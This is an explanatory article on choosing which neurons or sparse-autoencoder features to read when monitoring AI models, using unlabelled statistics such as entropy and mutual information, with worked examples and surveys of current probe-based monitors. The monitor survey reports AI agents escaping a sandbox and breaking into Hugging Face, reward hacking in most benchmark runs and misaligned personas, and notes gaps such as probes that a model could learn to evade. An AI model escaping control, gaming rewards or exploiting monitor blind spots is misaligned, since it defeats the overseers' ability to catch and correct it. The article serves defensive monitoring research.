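# Selecting which internal features of AI models to monitor without labelled data

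## What a monitor reads inside a model, and why it reads only part

Activation monitoring means watching the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it runs, to catch behaviour that its output may not reveal. A large model computes far more of these numbers than anyone can store or understand, so the builder of a monitor (the program that reads them and raises a flag or keeps a record) has to pick a few. Most builders pick them using examples that a person has labelled as safe or unsafe. Label-free selection uses only the statistics of the numbers. Statisticians have studied this kind of choice for decades, under names such as feature selection and sensor placement. Its use inside AI models is recent, and most of the direct tests come from small networks.

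### Activations and channels

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps. An input, such as an image or a passage of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers using weights set during training and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. A monitor reads activations rather than weights because activations vary with what the model is computing at that moment, while weights stay the same from one input to the next. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations hold rich information about a model's computations but, as lists of raw numbers, are opaque to a human reader.

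A channel, in the sense used throughout, is any single internal quantity that a program can read out as one number for each input. The most familiar kind is the neuron, which computes

a = f(w·x + b)

where x is the list of numbers arriving from the layer below, w holds the neuron's weights, b is a constant and f is some simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional channels instead. Here the network slides one small filter across the whole picture and gets a grid of values, one per position, from which a monitor can take the largest or the average.

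Transformers, the design behind today's language models, also have a residual stream, which is a list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds its output to these numbers. Each number is called a coordinate and can also serve as a channel. But the arithmetic doesn't give any single coordinate its own meaning, so researchers usually look for concepts as directions, which are weighted mixtures of many coordinates.

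### Mixed neurons and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are flawed channels for a monitor because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* recounts how one neuron in an image-recognition model fires for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, but any one input contains only a few of them, so training can spread each concept over many neurons and let the patterns overlap without much interference. A single neuron's activation can therefore mix several concepts.

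A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the blending. It is a second, smaller network that takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as a longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, from which it then rebuilds x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. W, D, b and c are learned, commonly by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing.

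OpenAI used SAEs this way on GPT‑4o to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after a model learns to give wrong answers in one narrow field. Its researchers found a set of "misaligned persona" features that were more active in the misaligned models. Although training an SAE takes no labels, the researchers used something like a label to find these features, because they knew which models had gone wrong and could look for what had changed.

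SAEs also make the selection problem bigger. They replace a few thousand coordinates with a dictionary that can have many times as many entries, several of which may respond to much the same thing.

People now disagree about whether the blending is as bad as it once seemed. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the apparent disorder comes largely from poor tools. He thinks the fox-and-car neuron detects pointed objects, because it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's muzzle or a snail's shell. In 2023 he interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT‑2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, cites preliminary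 audits of a newer model, Qwen3‑32B, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. He warns that nobody has measured a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

If Cammarata is right, a monitor could read neurons directly and avoid the computation and reconstruction errors of an SAE. There would still be hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, and knowing a neuron's main function would not reveal everything it does. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises this second problem in Hindustan Times, saying that a neuron for pointed objects might take part in something quite different when it fires together with another neuron.

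### Why the monitor has a budget

The budget, written k, is the number of channels that the monitor may read. One reason for a budget is that, although the model computes its activations anyway, each one the monitor reads must be moved off the chip, stored and processed. GPT‑2 XL is tiny by present standards, but recording all its neurons at two bytes each would take about 0.6 megabytes per token. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) cites an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that involved 481 million transcripts. If each transcript were only two thousand tokens long, recording every neuron in a model the size of GPT‑2 XL would take roughly 590 petabytes. Recording ten channels would take about 19 terabytes, an amount of storage that is easy to buy.

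Explaining what a neuron responds to takes more work than storing its activations, but an alarm from neuron 88,213 is no use to the person on call unless someone has worked out what that neuron responds to. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now do part of this work without labels. The researchers jointly train one language model to turn an activation into a text description and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter by Johannes Gasteiger, notes that the explanations invent specific details, so recurring themes deserve more trust than particulars. It also notes that the method generates hundreds of tokens to interpret a single activation. That much computation is practical for an audit, but hardly for monitoring every channel on every token.

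Then there are false alarms. Suppose each channel has its own threshold and crosses it by accident on a fraction α of harmless inputs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k channels raises a false alarm on a harmless input is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at one in a thousand, ten channels give a false alarm on about 1% of harmless inputs and a thousand channels on about 63%. The operator can lower this rate by raising every threshold, but each channel then misses more real cases. Channels that duplicate one another add fewer new false alarms, because their false alarms tend to coincide, but they also add hardly any new detections and still take up places in the budget.

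### How developers monitor activations now

The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the baseline method, which is to train a logistic regression classifier on one layer's activations using a labelled dataset. The probe computes a weighted sum of all the coordinates in the layer and converts it to a probability. It needs no separate selection step because the labels determine how much weight each coordinate gets.

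OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the company's layered defences, which start with activation probes (Layer 0), followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many possible risks as they can and accepts false alarms as a result. The reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, which takes far more computation per case.

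Frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this decision to the sensitivity of the probes.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes pass as harmless. It does this because it is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to a Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). This random sampling is the only part of the first screen that requires no prior idea of what to look for.

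OpenAI's reported results are for the system as a whole. In July 2026 its agents escaped a sandbox (an environment meant to cut them off from the internet) and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the point in the recording when the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. In September the monitors caught a real escape during a training run within 15 minutes. If that run was one of those that bypass Layer 0, the later layers caught the escape. Neither case measures how much the activation probes contribute or whether a different choice of channels would have worked better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*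 (2026), dated 18 November, reports that the company monitors frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings.

Goodfire's probes, announced on 17 September 2026, are designed to detect reward hacking, which is getting the reward for a task by a shortcut such as copying the answer key. The company reports finding reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common benchmarks. It located the internal signal by difference-in-means, averaging the activations over contrasting groups of simple synthetic code examples and subtracting one average from the other. The resulting direction separates the groups.

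To check that the direction was meaningful, they searched internet text for the passages that activate it most. These included one about computer makers tuning machines to do well on a speed test and another about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither is a code example, which makes it less likely that the direction merely tracks a quirk of the synthetic set. Goodfire, a company with an interest in promoting the method, also reports that the probes catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data.

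Other developers have decided which channels to read by picking one layer or using them all. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) compares two systems in which probes screen traffic and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system reads all layers, while Google DeepMind's reads a single middle layer. Both target misuse by people, and neither addresses a model that has learned to evade its probe.

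All of these monitors depend on labels, and none uses unlabelled statistics to select its channels. Goodfire's synthetic examples are labelled, because the researchers know which group each one belongs to. Tillman and Mossing's baseline starts from a labelled dataset. OpenAI's Layer 0 almost certainly depends on labels too, because it is made of trained classifiers, which have to learn from examples what counts as concerning.

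### When labels are missing

A monitor doesn't always need many labels. In an older experiment on sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears), Anthropic built a detector from a single difference in middle-layer activations, between answering "yes" and answering "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector almost perfectly separated coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not. So the case for doing without labels is weak when someone can describe the failure in a sentence.

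Nobody can write contrasting examples for a failure that nobody has thought of, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe built for deception to react to some other fault. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, notes that Goodfire's more recent work, which uses probe signals in training, has the same limit, because it works only on thoughts that researchers have already catalogued. Examples of rare faults are also hard to collect. If a fault occurs once in a million transcripts, a team that reads a thousand by hand will probably find none.

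New models raise a more routine version of the same problem. The features of a newly trained SAE have index numbers but no names, and feature 4,012 in the new dictionary is unrelated to feature 4,012 in the old one. Until someone names the features, only statistics are available for choosing which ones to monitor.

### The selection problem

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the channels. Run the model on N unlabelled inputs and record every channel for each, which gives a table with N rows and n columns. The full recording happens once, on a sample, so that the monitor can afterwards read only a few columns. The task is then:

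choose S ⊆ {1, …, n} with |S| = k so as to maximise F(S)

where F is a score computed from the table alone. Trying every set is out of the question. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 channels from 1,000, and a computer that scored a billion sets a second would need some eight million years. The choice of F matters even more than the search, and most candidates for F rest on a few quantities from information theory.

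Entropy is the average uncertainty about a channel's value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the values that X can take and p(x) is how often it takes each. A channel that is on for half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is on for one input in a thousand has about 0.011 bits. Real activations are decimal numbers, so an analyst has to sort them into bins before using this formula, and the width of the bins changes the answer.

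Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one channel reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two channels that are each on half the time share 1 bit if they always agree, about 0.53 bits if they agree on 90% of inputs, and 0 bits if they are independent.

Redundancy is information in a channel that the other selected channels already supply. It depends on the whole set of selected channels. For example, a channel that is on exactly when at least one of two selected channels is on adds no information, because those two together determine its value, even though neither does alone.

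The relevance of channel i is I(Xᵢ; Y), which measures how much information Xᵢ gives about Y, the property the monitor is meant to detect. A channel that is on in exactly the runs where the model cheats has the maximum possible relevance to cheating. A channel that tracks whether the input is in French has no relevance to cheating if cheating is equally common in every language.

With labels, the obvious score would be I(X_S; Y), the information that the chosen channels jointly carry about Y. A label-free method can't compute this relevance, but it can still compute entropy and redundancy. It therefore has to assume that channels which vary a lot and overlap little also carry information about Y. That assumption fails for a channel of random noise, which has high entropy and no redundancy but carries no information about Y.

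How often the bet succeeds depends partly on where the channels come from. A fixed signal is a channel with a relation to the underlying variables that the experimenter builds in, so it never changes. For example, a program tosses a simulated coin for each input and writes the result into a channel, reversing one result in ten at random. That channel carries 0.53 bits about the coin however long the experiment runs, and because the experimenter knows how each toss landed, it is easy to check whether a method picked the right channels. A learned signal is a channel that gets this relation from training, and more training can change it. An example is a neuron that has come to fire for pointed shapes. Every channel in a deployed language model is a learned signal, so a set of channels that suits the model today may suit it less well after the next round of training.

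## Scoring channels and subtracting the information they share

The simplest way to choose channels without labels is to score each one from its own recorded values and keep the k highest. This takes little compute, but it tends to select channels that duplicate one another. The usual fix is a pairwise penalty, which lowers a candidate's score by the information the candidate shares with each channel already chosen. The penalty removes plain copies, but not subtler redundancy or noise.

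### Scores for one channel at a time

The common single-channel scores are mean activity, variance and entropy. If xⱼ(t) is the value of channel j on input t, then over N inputs

mean: μⱼ = (1/N) Σₜ xⱼ(t)

variance: vⱼ = (1/N) Σₜ (xⱼ(t) − μⱼ)²

and the entropy H(Xⱼ) follows from how often the values fall into each bin.

Mean activity is a poor guide, because a channel stuck at 5 on every input has a high mean but reveals nothing about the input. Counting zeros has a similar weakness. Engineers who prune networks (remove parts of a trained network to make it smaller) have used the average percentage of zeros, or APoZ, to score filters. Luo and Wu (2017), in *An Entropy-based Pruning Method for CNN Compression*, argue that a filter whose output hardly changes carries little information, yet APoZ cannot identify it unless the output is zero. They instead average each filter's output grid into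 one number per image, sort the numbers into bins and score the filter by the entropy of the result.

According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this method shrank VGG16, an image network, more than 16-fold with a 1.56% loss in accuracy. Removing small weights gave a 13-fold reduction, and APoZ gave a 2.7-fold reduction. But Luo and Wu retrain the network after pruning, so these figures show how well a smaller network can recover, whereas monitoring uses the channels without retraining them.

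Variance gives the stuck channel a score of zero, but it depends on the channel's units. For a neuron that turns negative values into zero, multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the neuron's variance 100 times larger. Entropy doesn't change under this rescaling if the bins scale with the channel's range. Variance and entropy rank on/off channels in the same order, since both are highest when a channel is on for half of all inputs. Both also rank a channel that fires once in a thousand inputs near the bottom, which is a problem if the monitor is looking for a rare fault.

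High entropy doesn't make a neuron important either. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained small networks on image datasets, ranked their neurons and set the outputs of more and more of the lowest-ranked ones to zero. In networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, removing the lowest-entropy neurons hurt performance more than removing neurons at random. Neurons in deeper layers generally had higher entropy, so ranking the whole network partly sorted neurons by layer. The researchers advise against comparing such scores between layers, and note that a neuron that separates one class from all the others can have low entropy.

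Even a perfect score would pick duplicates if it rated each channel separately, because identical channels have the same mean, variance and entropy and so rank together. If a layer contains ten near-copies of its highest-variance channel, a monitor limited to the ten top-ranked channels could read nearly the same signal ten times. In *Superpixel-based Unsupervised Band Selection for Classification of Hyperspectral Images*, Yang, Bruzzone and colleagues describe this problem in remote sensing, where a camera records hundreds of neighbouring wavelengths. Methods that rank the wavelengths by variance often ignore the correlation between them and pick ones that contain similar information. Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that no method that assesses features individually can account for redundancy.

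### Replacing relevance with entropy

Statisticians who have labels met the same problem, and their best-known answer is "minimum redundancy, maximum relevance", or mRMR. Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information criteria of max-dependency, max-relevance, and min-redundancy*, wanted the set of features with the strongest joint dependence on the label. That quantity is hard to compute directly, so they derived a substitute that suits adding one feature at a time. *Optimal Data Reduction under Information-Theoretic Criteria* (2025) gives the version that scores a whole set S:

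(1/|S|) Σ_{j∈S} I(Xⱼ; Y) − (1/|S|²) Σ_{j,k∈S} I(Xⱼ; Xₖ)

Here Y is the label and |S| is the number of features in the set. The first term is the average relevance, and the second is the average overlap. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) explains that without the second term, the rule tends to select features that are highly correlated with one another.

An analyst builds the set one feature at a time, scoring each remaining candidate by its relevance minus a penalty for overlap with the features already selected and adding the one with the highest score. The survey *Feature Selection* (2016) describes an earlier rule in which the penalty is the summed overlap multiplied by a freely chosen weight. In mRMR, the weight is one over the number of features already selected, so the penalty is the average overlap.

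The label-free version replaces relevance with entropy:

J(j) = H(Xⱼ) − (β/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} I(Xⱼ; Xₛ)

β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0 the rule is plain entropy ranking, and at β = 1 it deducts the full average overlap. The first channel faces no penalty because nothing is in S yet.

There are two arguments for the swap. One is that I(Xⱼ; Y) can never exceed H(Xⱼ), so entropy is an upper limit on what a channel could reveal about any property at all. That is weak support, as random noise shows. The better argument treats the full list of channels as the thing to predict. Once the values are in bins,

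I(X_S; X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X_S)

because the chosen channels are part of the list and therefore determine their own share of it. So the set that preserves the most information about the whole layer is the set with the highest joint entropy. Adding up the single entropies overstates this joint entropy whenever channels overlap, and the penalty is a rough correction. On this argument the score finds channels that summarise the layer's activity. A builder who wants to catch a particular fault still has to hope that the fault makes up a visible part of that activity.

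### Published label-free versions

The closest published relative comes from remote sensing. Feng, Jiao and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised feature selection based on maximum information and minimum redundancy*, began with a joint criterion for preserving the information in all the original features. They found the joint distribution too hard to calculate and derived a pairwise criterion, MIMR (maximum information, minimum redundancy). For a set of s features, Tschannerl, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *MIMR-DGSA*, write it as

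Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − (2/(s − 1)) Σ_{i<j} I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ)

The formula subtracts shared information in the same way as J. Each pair involves two features, so the total equals the sum, over all members of the set, of a member's entropy minus the average information it shares with the other s − 1. This is J with β = 1, applied to every member in turn. MIMR also follows from the mRMR formula for a whole set if H(Xⱼ) replaces I(Xⱼ; Y) and the double sum includes the terms where j = k, for which I(Xⱼ; Xⱼ) = H(Xⱼ). The result is MIMR multiplied by (s − 1)/s², which is constant for a fixed budget, so MIMR and the modified mRMR formula rank sets of the same size identically.

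Suárez-Marcote, Vishwasrao and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Spatial Data*, deduct only the largest overlap:

score(P) = H(P) − max_{Q∈S} I(P; Q)

P is a candidate patch of an image, summarised by a simple descriptor, and S holds the patches already selected. The method first finds small patches with high entropy, then applies the score, and finally keeps the highest-entropy pixels in each chosen patch. The researchers selected 10% of the pixels in images of handwritten characters and trained a classifier on those pixels alone. They compared the result with variance ranking and with labelled mRMR:

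| Dataset and image size | Variance ranking | Labelled mRMR | Entropy minus largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 28×28 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.944 |
| MNIST, 64×64 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.958 |
| EMNIST (47 classes), 28×28 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.706 |
| EMNIST, 64×64 | 0.830 | 0.831 | 0.857 |

The numbers are classification accuracies. The label-free method beats a labelled one in three of these four rows, but images suit it unusually well. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so almost any rule that spreads the selection over the picture will help, and the patch step already does some of that spreading. The neurons of an ordinary layer have no such layout. Suárez-Marcote and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they didn't include randomly chosen pixels in the comparison. That baseline matters because when Chelly and colleagues compared their own method and nine competitors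 with random selection on 23 datasets, several recent methods did no better than random.

Researchers have used similar ideas to prune neural networks. *Large Language Model Pruning* (2024) treats the value of every neuron as a feature, so that removing neurons becomes feature selection. Its unsupervised version uses the mutual information between neurons to decide which to remove. In *Filter Pruning based on Information Capacity and Independence*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) score each filter of an image network by a weighted sum of an entropy-based "capacity" and its independence from the other filters. They compute both from the weights alone, without recorded activations. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, they removed 69.3% of the parameters and lost 2.64% in accuracy after retraining. Their score resembles J in structure, but weights alone don't show how often a channel is active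 on the inputs a deployed model receives.

### Six channels worked through

A small example with known answers shows which shared information the pairwise penalty detects and which it misses. Let a, b and c be independent fair bits, drawn anew for each input. A monitor can read six channels: a; an exact copy of a; b; (a AND b), which is on only when both are on; (a XOR b), which is on when exactly one of them is on; and c.

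Five of the channels are each on for half of all inputs, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The other channel, (a AND b), is on for a quarter of inputs and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Ranking by entropy alone therefore ties five channels for first place and can select both a and its copy.

Suppose the monitor has already chosen a, and β = 1. The penalty works as intended at this step. The copy shares its whole bit with a, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. Bit b shares nothing with a and scores 1. When a is off, (a AND b) must be off. When a is on, (a AND b) equals b and has one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so (a AND b) shares 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits with a and scores 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5.

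Now add b to the chosen set. The values of a and b fix three of the four remaining channels completely, which means that only c can supply anything new. The scores look quite different:

| Candidate | Entropy | J with a chosen | J with a and b chosen | Entropy minus largest overlap, a and b chosen | New information, a and b chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy of a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
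| a XOR b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most serious error is that the channel (a XOR b) keeps its full score, even though a and b together determine it exactly. Knowing only a or only b doesn't reduce the uncertainty about (a XOR b), so each pairwise term is zero. Changing β doesn't help, because it multiplies those zero terms.

The copy of a shows another weakness, as its score has risen from 0 to 0.5. J deducts the average of its overlap with a (1 bit) and with b (none). The effect grows as more channels are chosen. With ten independent fair bits chosen, an exact duplicate of one of them scores 0.9, while a new channel that is independent of all ten and on for 10% of inputs scores only 0.47, so the monitor would choose the duplicate first. Deducting the largest overlap, as Suárez-Marcote and colleagues do, keeps the duplicate at 0. Deducting the sum of the overlaps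 would too, but it can count the same shared information many times. For example, a 1-bit candidate that shares the same 0.2 bits with each of ten chosen channels would lose 2 bits.

Channel c may be only noise, but it still scores 1 at every stage, as high as a useful new signal. Adjusting the penalty can't change that, because c has no overlap to deduct.

### Rewarding channels that resemble others

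One response to the noise problem is to replace entropy as the measure of relevance. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *An Unsupervised Feature Selection Approach Based on Mutual Information*, keep the penalty for redundancy but judge a feature's relevance by its dependence on a latent class, an unobserved grouping of the data. The other channels can serve as a simple stand-in for the latent class, on the reasoning that real structure, unlike noise, appears in several channels.

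In the six-channel case, this correctly ranks c last, because c shares 0 bits with the other five channels. But it ranks a and its copy first, with a total of 1.31 bits each, mostly because they duplicate each other. Bits b and (a XOR b) get 0.31 each, all of it shared with (a AND b). Without that channel, b would score 0 and look just like noise. Dutta, Minerva and colleagues (2026) use a similar ranking for city sensors in *Information Density as a Quantitative Measure for AI-enabled Virtual Sensing*. They find each sensor's main direction of variation, measure its angle to those of all the other sensors, and keep the sensors with the smallest average angle. A rule like this finds typical channels, but by itself it can pick several that are typical in the same way.

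Coverage deals with both problems at once by rewarding a candidate for what it reveals about channels the monitor doesn't read. Zhang, Fakhrmoosavi and Zaghi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Traffic Sensor Placement with Graph-Based Macroscopic Traffic-State Reconstruction*, choose road links for traffic sensors with the score

Δᵢ(S) = Gᵢ(S) + Oᵢ − α Σ_{s∈S} Rᵢₛ

Gᵢ is the coverage that candidate i would add. The method scores each link without a sensor by the most information any chosen sensor gives about it, and Gᵢ sums the increases in those scores, giving more weight to longer and wider roads. Oᵢ is a bonus for important links, Rᵢₛ is the overlap between two sensors, and α sets the weight of the penalty. In a simulation of Chicago's 4,805 links, a standard method based on linear correlations generally reconstructed traffic better than the information-based system when sensors covered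 0.5% to 2% of links. At 3%, the information-based system had 28.1% less error on test data. The two systems also used different reconstruction models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection score.

A monitor that scores by coverage is safer against noise but more likely to lose a signal that appears in only one place. Suppose Gᵢ is applied to the six channels with equal weights and ordinary mutual information, and a is chosen first. Noise bit c then gains 0, as it should. Bit b also gains 0, because the only other channel it carries information about is (a AND b), which a already covers equally well. The best next choice is (a AND b), with a gain of 0.62, even though a and b together would have determined every channel except c.

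### Scoring the set jointly

The error on (a XOR b) disappears if the score compares a candidate with all the chosen channels together. Conditional entropy does this:

H(Xⱼ | X_S) = H(X_S, Xⱼ) − H(X_S)

The conditional entropy of channel j given S is the uncertainty about j that remains once the values of all the channels in S are known. The last column of the table above shows it for each channel. The copy, (a AND b) and (a XOR b) all score 0, but the noise channel c still scores 1 bit, so joint scoring corrects the redundancy error but not the noise error.

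The analyst has to apply conditional entropy step by step. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) describes a related problem in the labelled setting. If a feature counts as essential only when no other feature can replace it, two identical features both fail the test, and a procedure that discards every feature that fails loses their signal altogether. Similarly, an analyst who compared every channel with all the others and deleted all those with zero conditional entropy at once would lose both a and its copy.

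Total correlation measures redundancy across a whole set:

TC(X₁, …, X_s) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, X_s)

For a, b and (a XOR b), the individual entropies add up to 3 bits, but the joint entropy is 2 bits because any two of the channels determine the third. The total correlation is therefore 1 bit, even though no two of the channels share any information. Adding a channel Xⱼ to a set S raises the total correlation by I(Xⱼ; X_S), the information that Xⱼ shares with the set as a whole. Subtracting this amount from the entropy of Xⱼ gives its conditional entropy given the set, so penalizing total correlation and scoring by conditional entropy select the same channel at each step.

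Both need the joint distribution, and the data needed to estimate it grow quickly with the number of channels. Ten on-off channels have 1,024 possible combinations, and ten channels with ten bins each have ten billion. The estimated joint entropy also cannot exceed log₂ N for N recorded inputs, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 inputs. It reaches that limit once every input produces a different combination, and from then on every remaining candidate appears to add nothing, even if it carries new information. Determinant scores avoid a table of every combination by measuring the overlap of a whole set from pairwise similarities, but with ordinary correlations they also miss the XOR, because it is uncorrelated with a and with b.

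Partial information decomposition (PID) asks a finer question about where information comes from. It takes two sources and a target and splits what the sources reveal about the target into four parts. Each source has a unique part (U₁ and U₂), both supply a redundant part (R), and a synergistic part (Syn) appears only when someone reads the sources together. To use PID for selection, treat two chosen channels as the sources and the candidate as the target:

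I(T; X₁) = U₁ + R

I(T; X₂) = U₂ + R

I(T; X₁, X₂) = U₁ + U₂ + R + Syn

These equations explain the errors in the pairwise penalty. Adding the first two equations counts R twice and leaves out Syn, as Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) observe about sums of this kind in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*. Together, a and b provide one bit of information about (a XOR b), all of it synergy, so the penalty captures none of it.

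Scoring channels one at a time can also hide relevance, even when labels are available. Vergara and Estévez give an example in which the label is on when x₁ is on or when exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is on. Neither x₂ nor x₃ alone carries any information about the label, but together they carry 0.31 bits, so scoring them separately would discard both.

With two sources, PID has four unknown parts but only three equations, so it needs an added definition, usually of redundancy. Makkeh and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many definitions to satisfy requirements that are partly incompatible. The choice of definition changes the results. When the target is (a AND b), for example, the equations fix the synergy at 0.19 bits more than the redundancy, but the redundancy can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.31 bits if no part may be negative. The number of parts also grows rapidly, from 4 with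 two sources to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five, so a monitor with a budget of ten cannot use the full decomposition as a routine score.

Amjad and colleagues nevertheless suggest PID as the way to overcome the limits of judging neurons one at a time, and some evidence from labelled data indicates that a small part of it helps. *Improving Mutual Information based Feature Selection by Boosting Unique Relevance* (2022) adds a reward for information about the label that only one feature supplies. Across six public datasets, this raised test accuracy by 2–3% compared with ordinary relevance-and-redundancy selection, while using 25–30% fewer features. The reward depends on the label, so a label-free method can't use it directly.

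### Estimating the scores from recorded activations

Every figure in the six-channel case was calculated from exact probabilities. A real monitor has to estimate those probabilities from a sample, and the channels it selects can depend heavily on the estimation method.

The usual first step is binning. The astronomy paper *Machine-assisted discovery of relationships in astronomy* (2013) explains that mRMR bins continuous data because the exact formula is often difficult to compute from a limited sample. If all channels share one bin width, a channel with a larger scale spreads over more bins and gets a higher entropy, which brings back the problem with units. If each bin instead holds the same number of inputs, every smoothly varying channel gets the maximum entropy. With ten bins, that is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and J then ranks channels by the penalty alone. Dividing each channel's own range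 into ten equal bins avoids both problems, but one extreme value can squeeze all the others into a single bin.

Some methods fit a smooth curve to the values instead of binning them. Tschannerl and colleagues do this for MIMR by placing a small bell curve on every data point. Unlike the entropy of binned values, the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, and it rises by exactly 1 bit when a channel's scale doubles. Mutual information doesn't change under such rescaling, so a score that subtracts one from the other can favour a channel just because its numbers are larger, unless the analyst first puts all channels on a common scale.

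Mutual information between continuous channels can also be infinite. Two identical channels, each sorted into m equally filled bins, share log₂ m bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten bins, 6.6 for a hundred and 10 for a thousand. Without noise, the shared information grows without limit as the bins get finer. The same holds whenever one continuous channel is an exact one-to-one function of another, for example twice its value plus three. This can happen in a neural network because a trained model normally gives the same activation each time it processes the same input. The estimate for such a pair then depends on the number of bins, or the precision with which the computer stores the numbers, and little on the network itself.

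Adding a fixed amount of noise before measuring makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the amount. Another option is to use correlation. MathWorks' *minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance feature selection*, a page with code for mRMR, notes that correlation or distance can replace mutual information in the rule. For two channels that jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with correlation ρ, the link is

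I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 1.2 bits and 0.999 to 4.5 bits, and the number of bits goes to infinity as the correlation approaches 1. Correlation takes little compute and stays between −1 and 1, but it can miss nonlinear relationships.

Small samples add a bias of their own. Two independent channels share no information, yet their estimated mutual information is almost always above zero, because chance makes some combinations of bins a little too common. If the channels have m and n bins and the sample holds N independent inputs, the average excess is about

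(m − 1)(n − 1) / (2N) nats

where a nat is 1.44 bits. The formula comes from a classical test of independence. Multiplying the estimate by 2N gives a statistic that, for independent channels and large samples, has an average of (m − 1)(n − 1). With 10 by 10 bins and 1,000 inputs the excess is 81/2,000, or about 0.04 nats.

That is small compared with the overlap between real duplicates, but it grows fast with finer bins. Zhang and colleagues' traffic study sorts each road link into as many as 16 states and estimates overlaps from 180 one-minute intervals. If all 16 states occur, the formula gives 225/360, or about 0.63 nats, for two unrelated links, out of a maximum possible overlap of 2.77. The formula is only a rough guide with so few observations, and successive minutes are not independent, which probably makes the false overlap larger. Recordings from a language model have the same problem,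 because neighbouring tokens come from the same text, so a million tokens provide far fewer than a million independent observations.

The bias can change the ranking because it varies between pairs. A channel that is usually zero fills fewer bins than one that is often active, so it has a smaller bias and receives a smaller penalty. An analyst can check for this by shuffling one channel's values across the inputs, which destroys any real relationship, and measuring the shared information again. Subtracting the shuffled result from the original estimate removes most of the bias.

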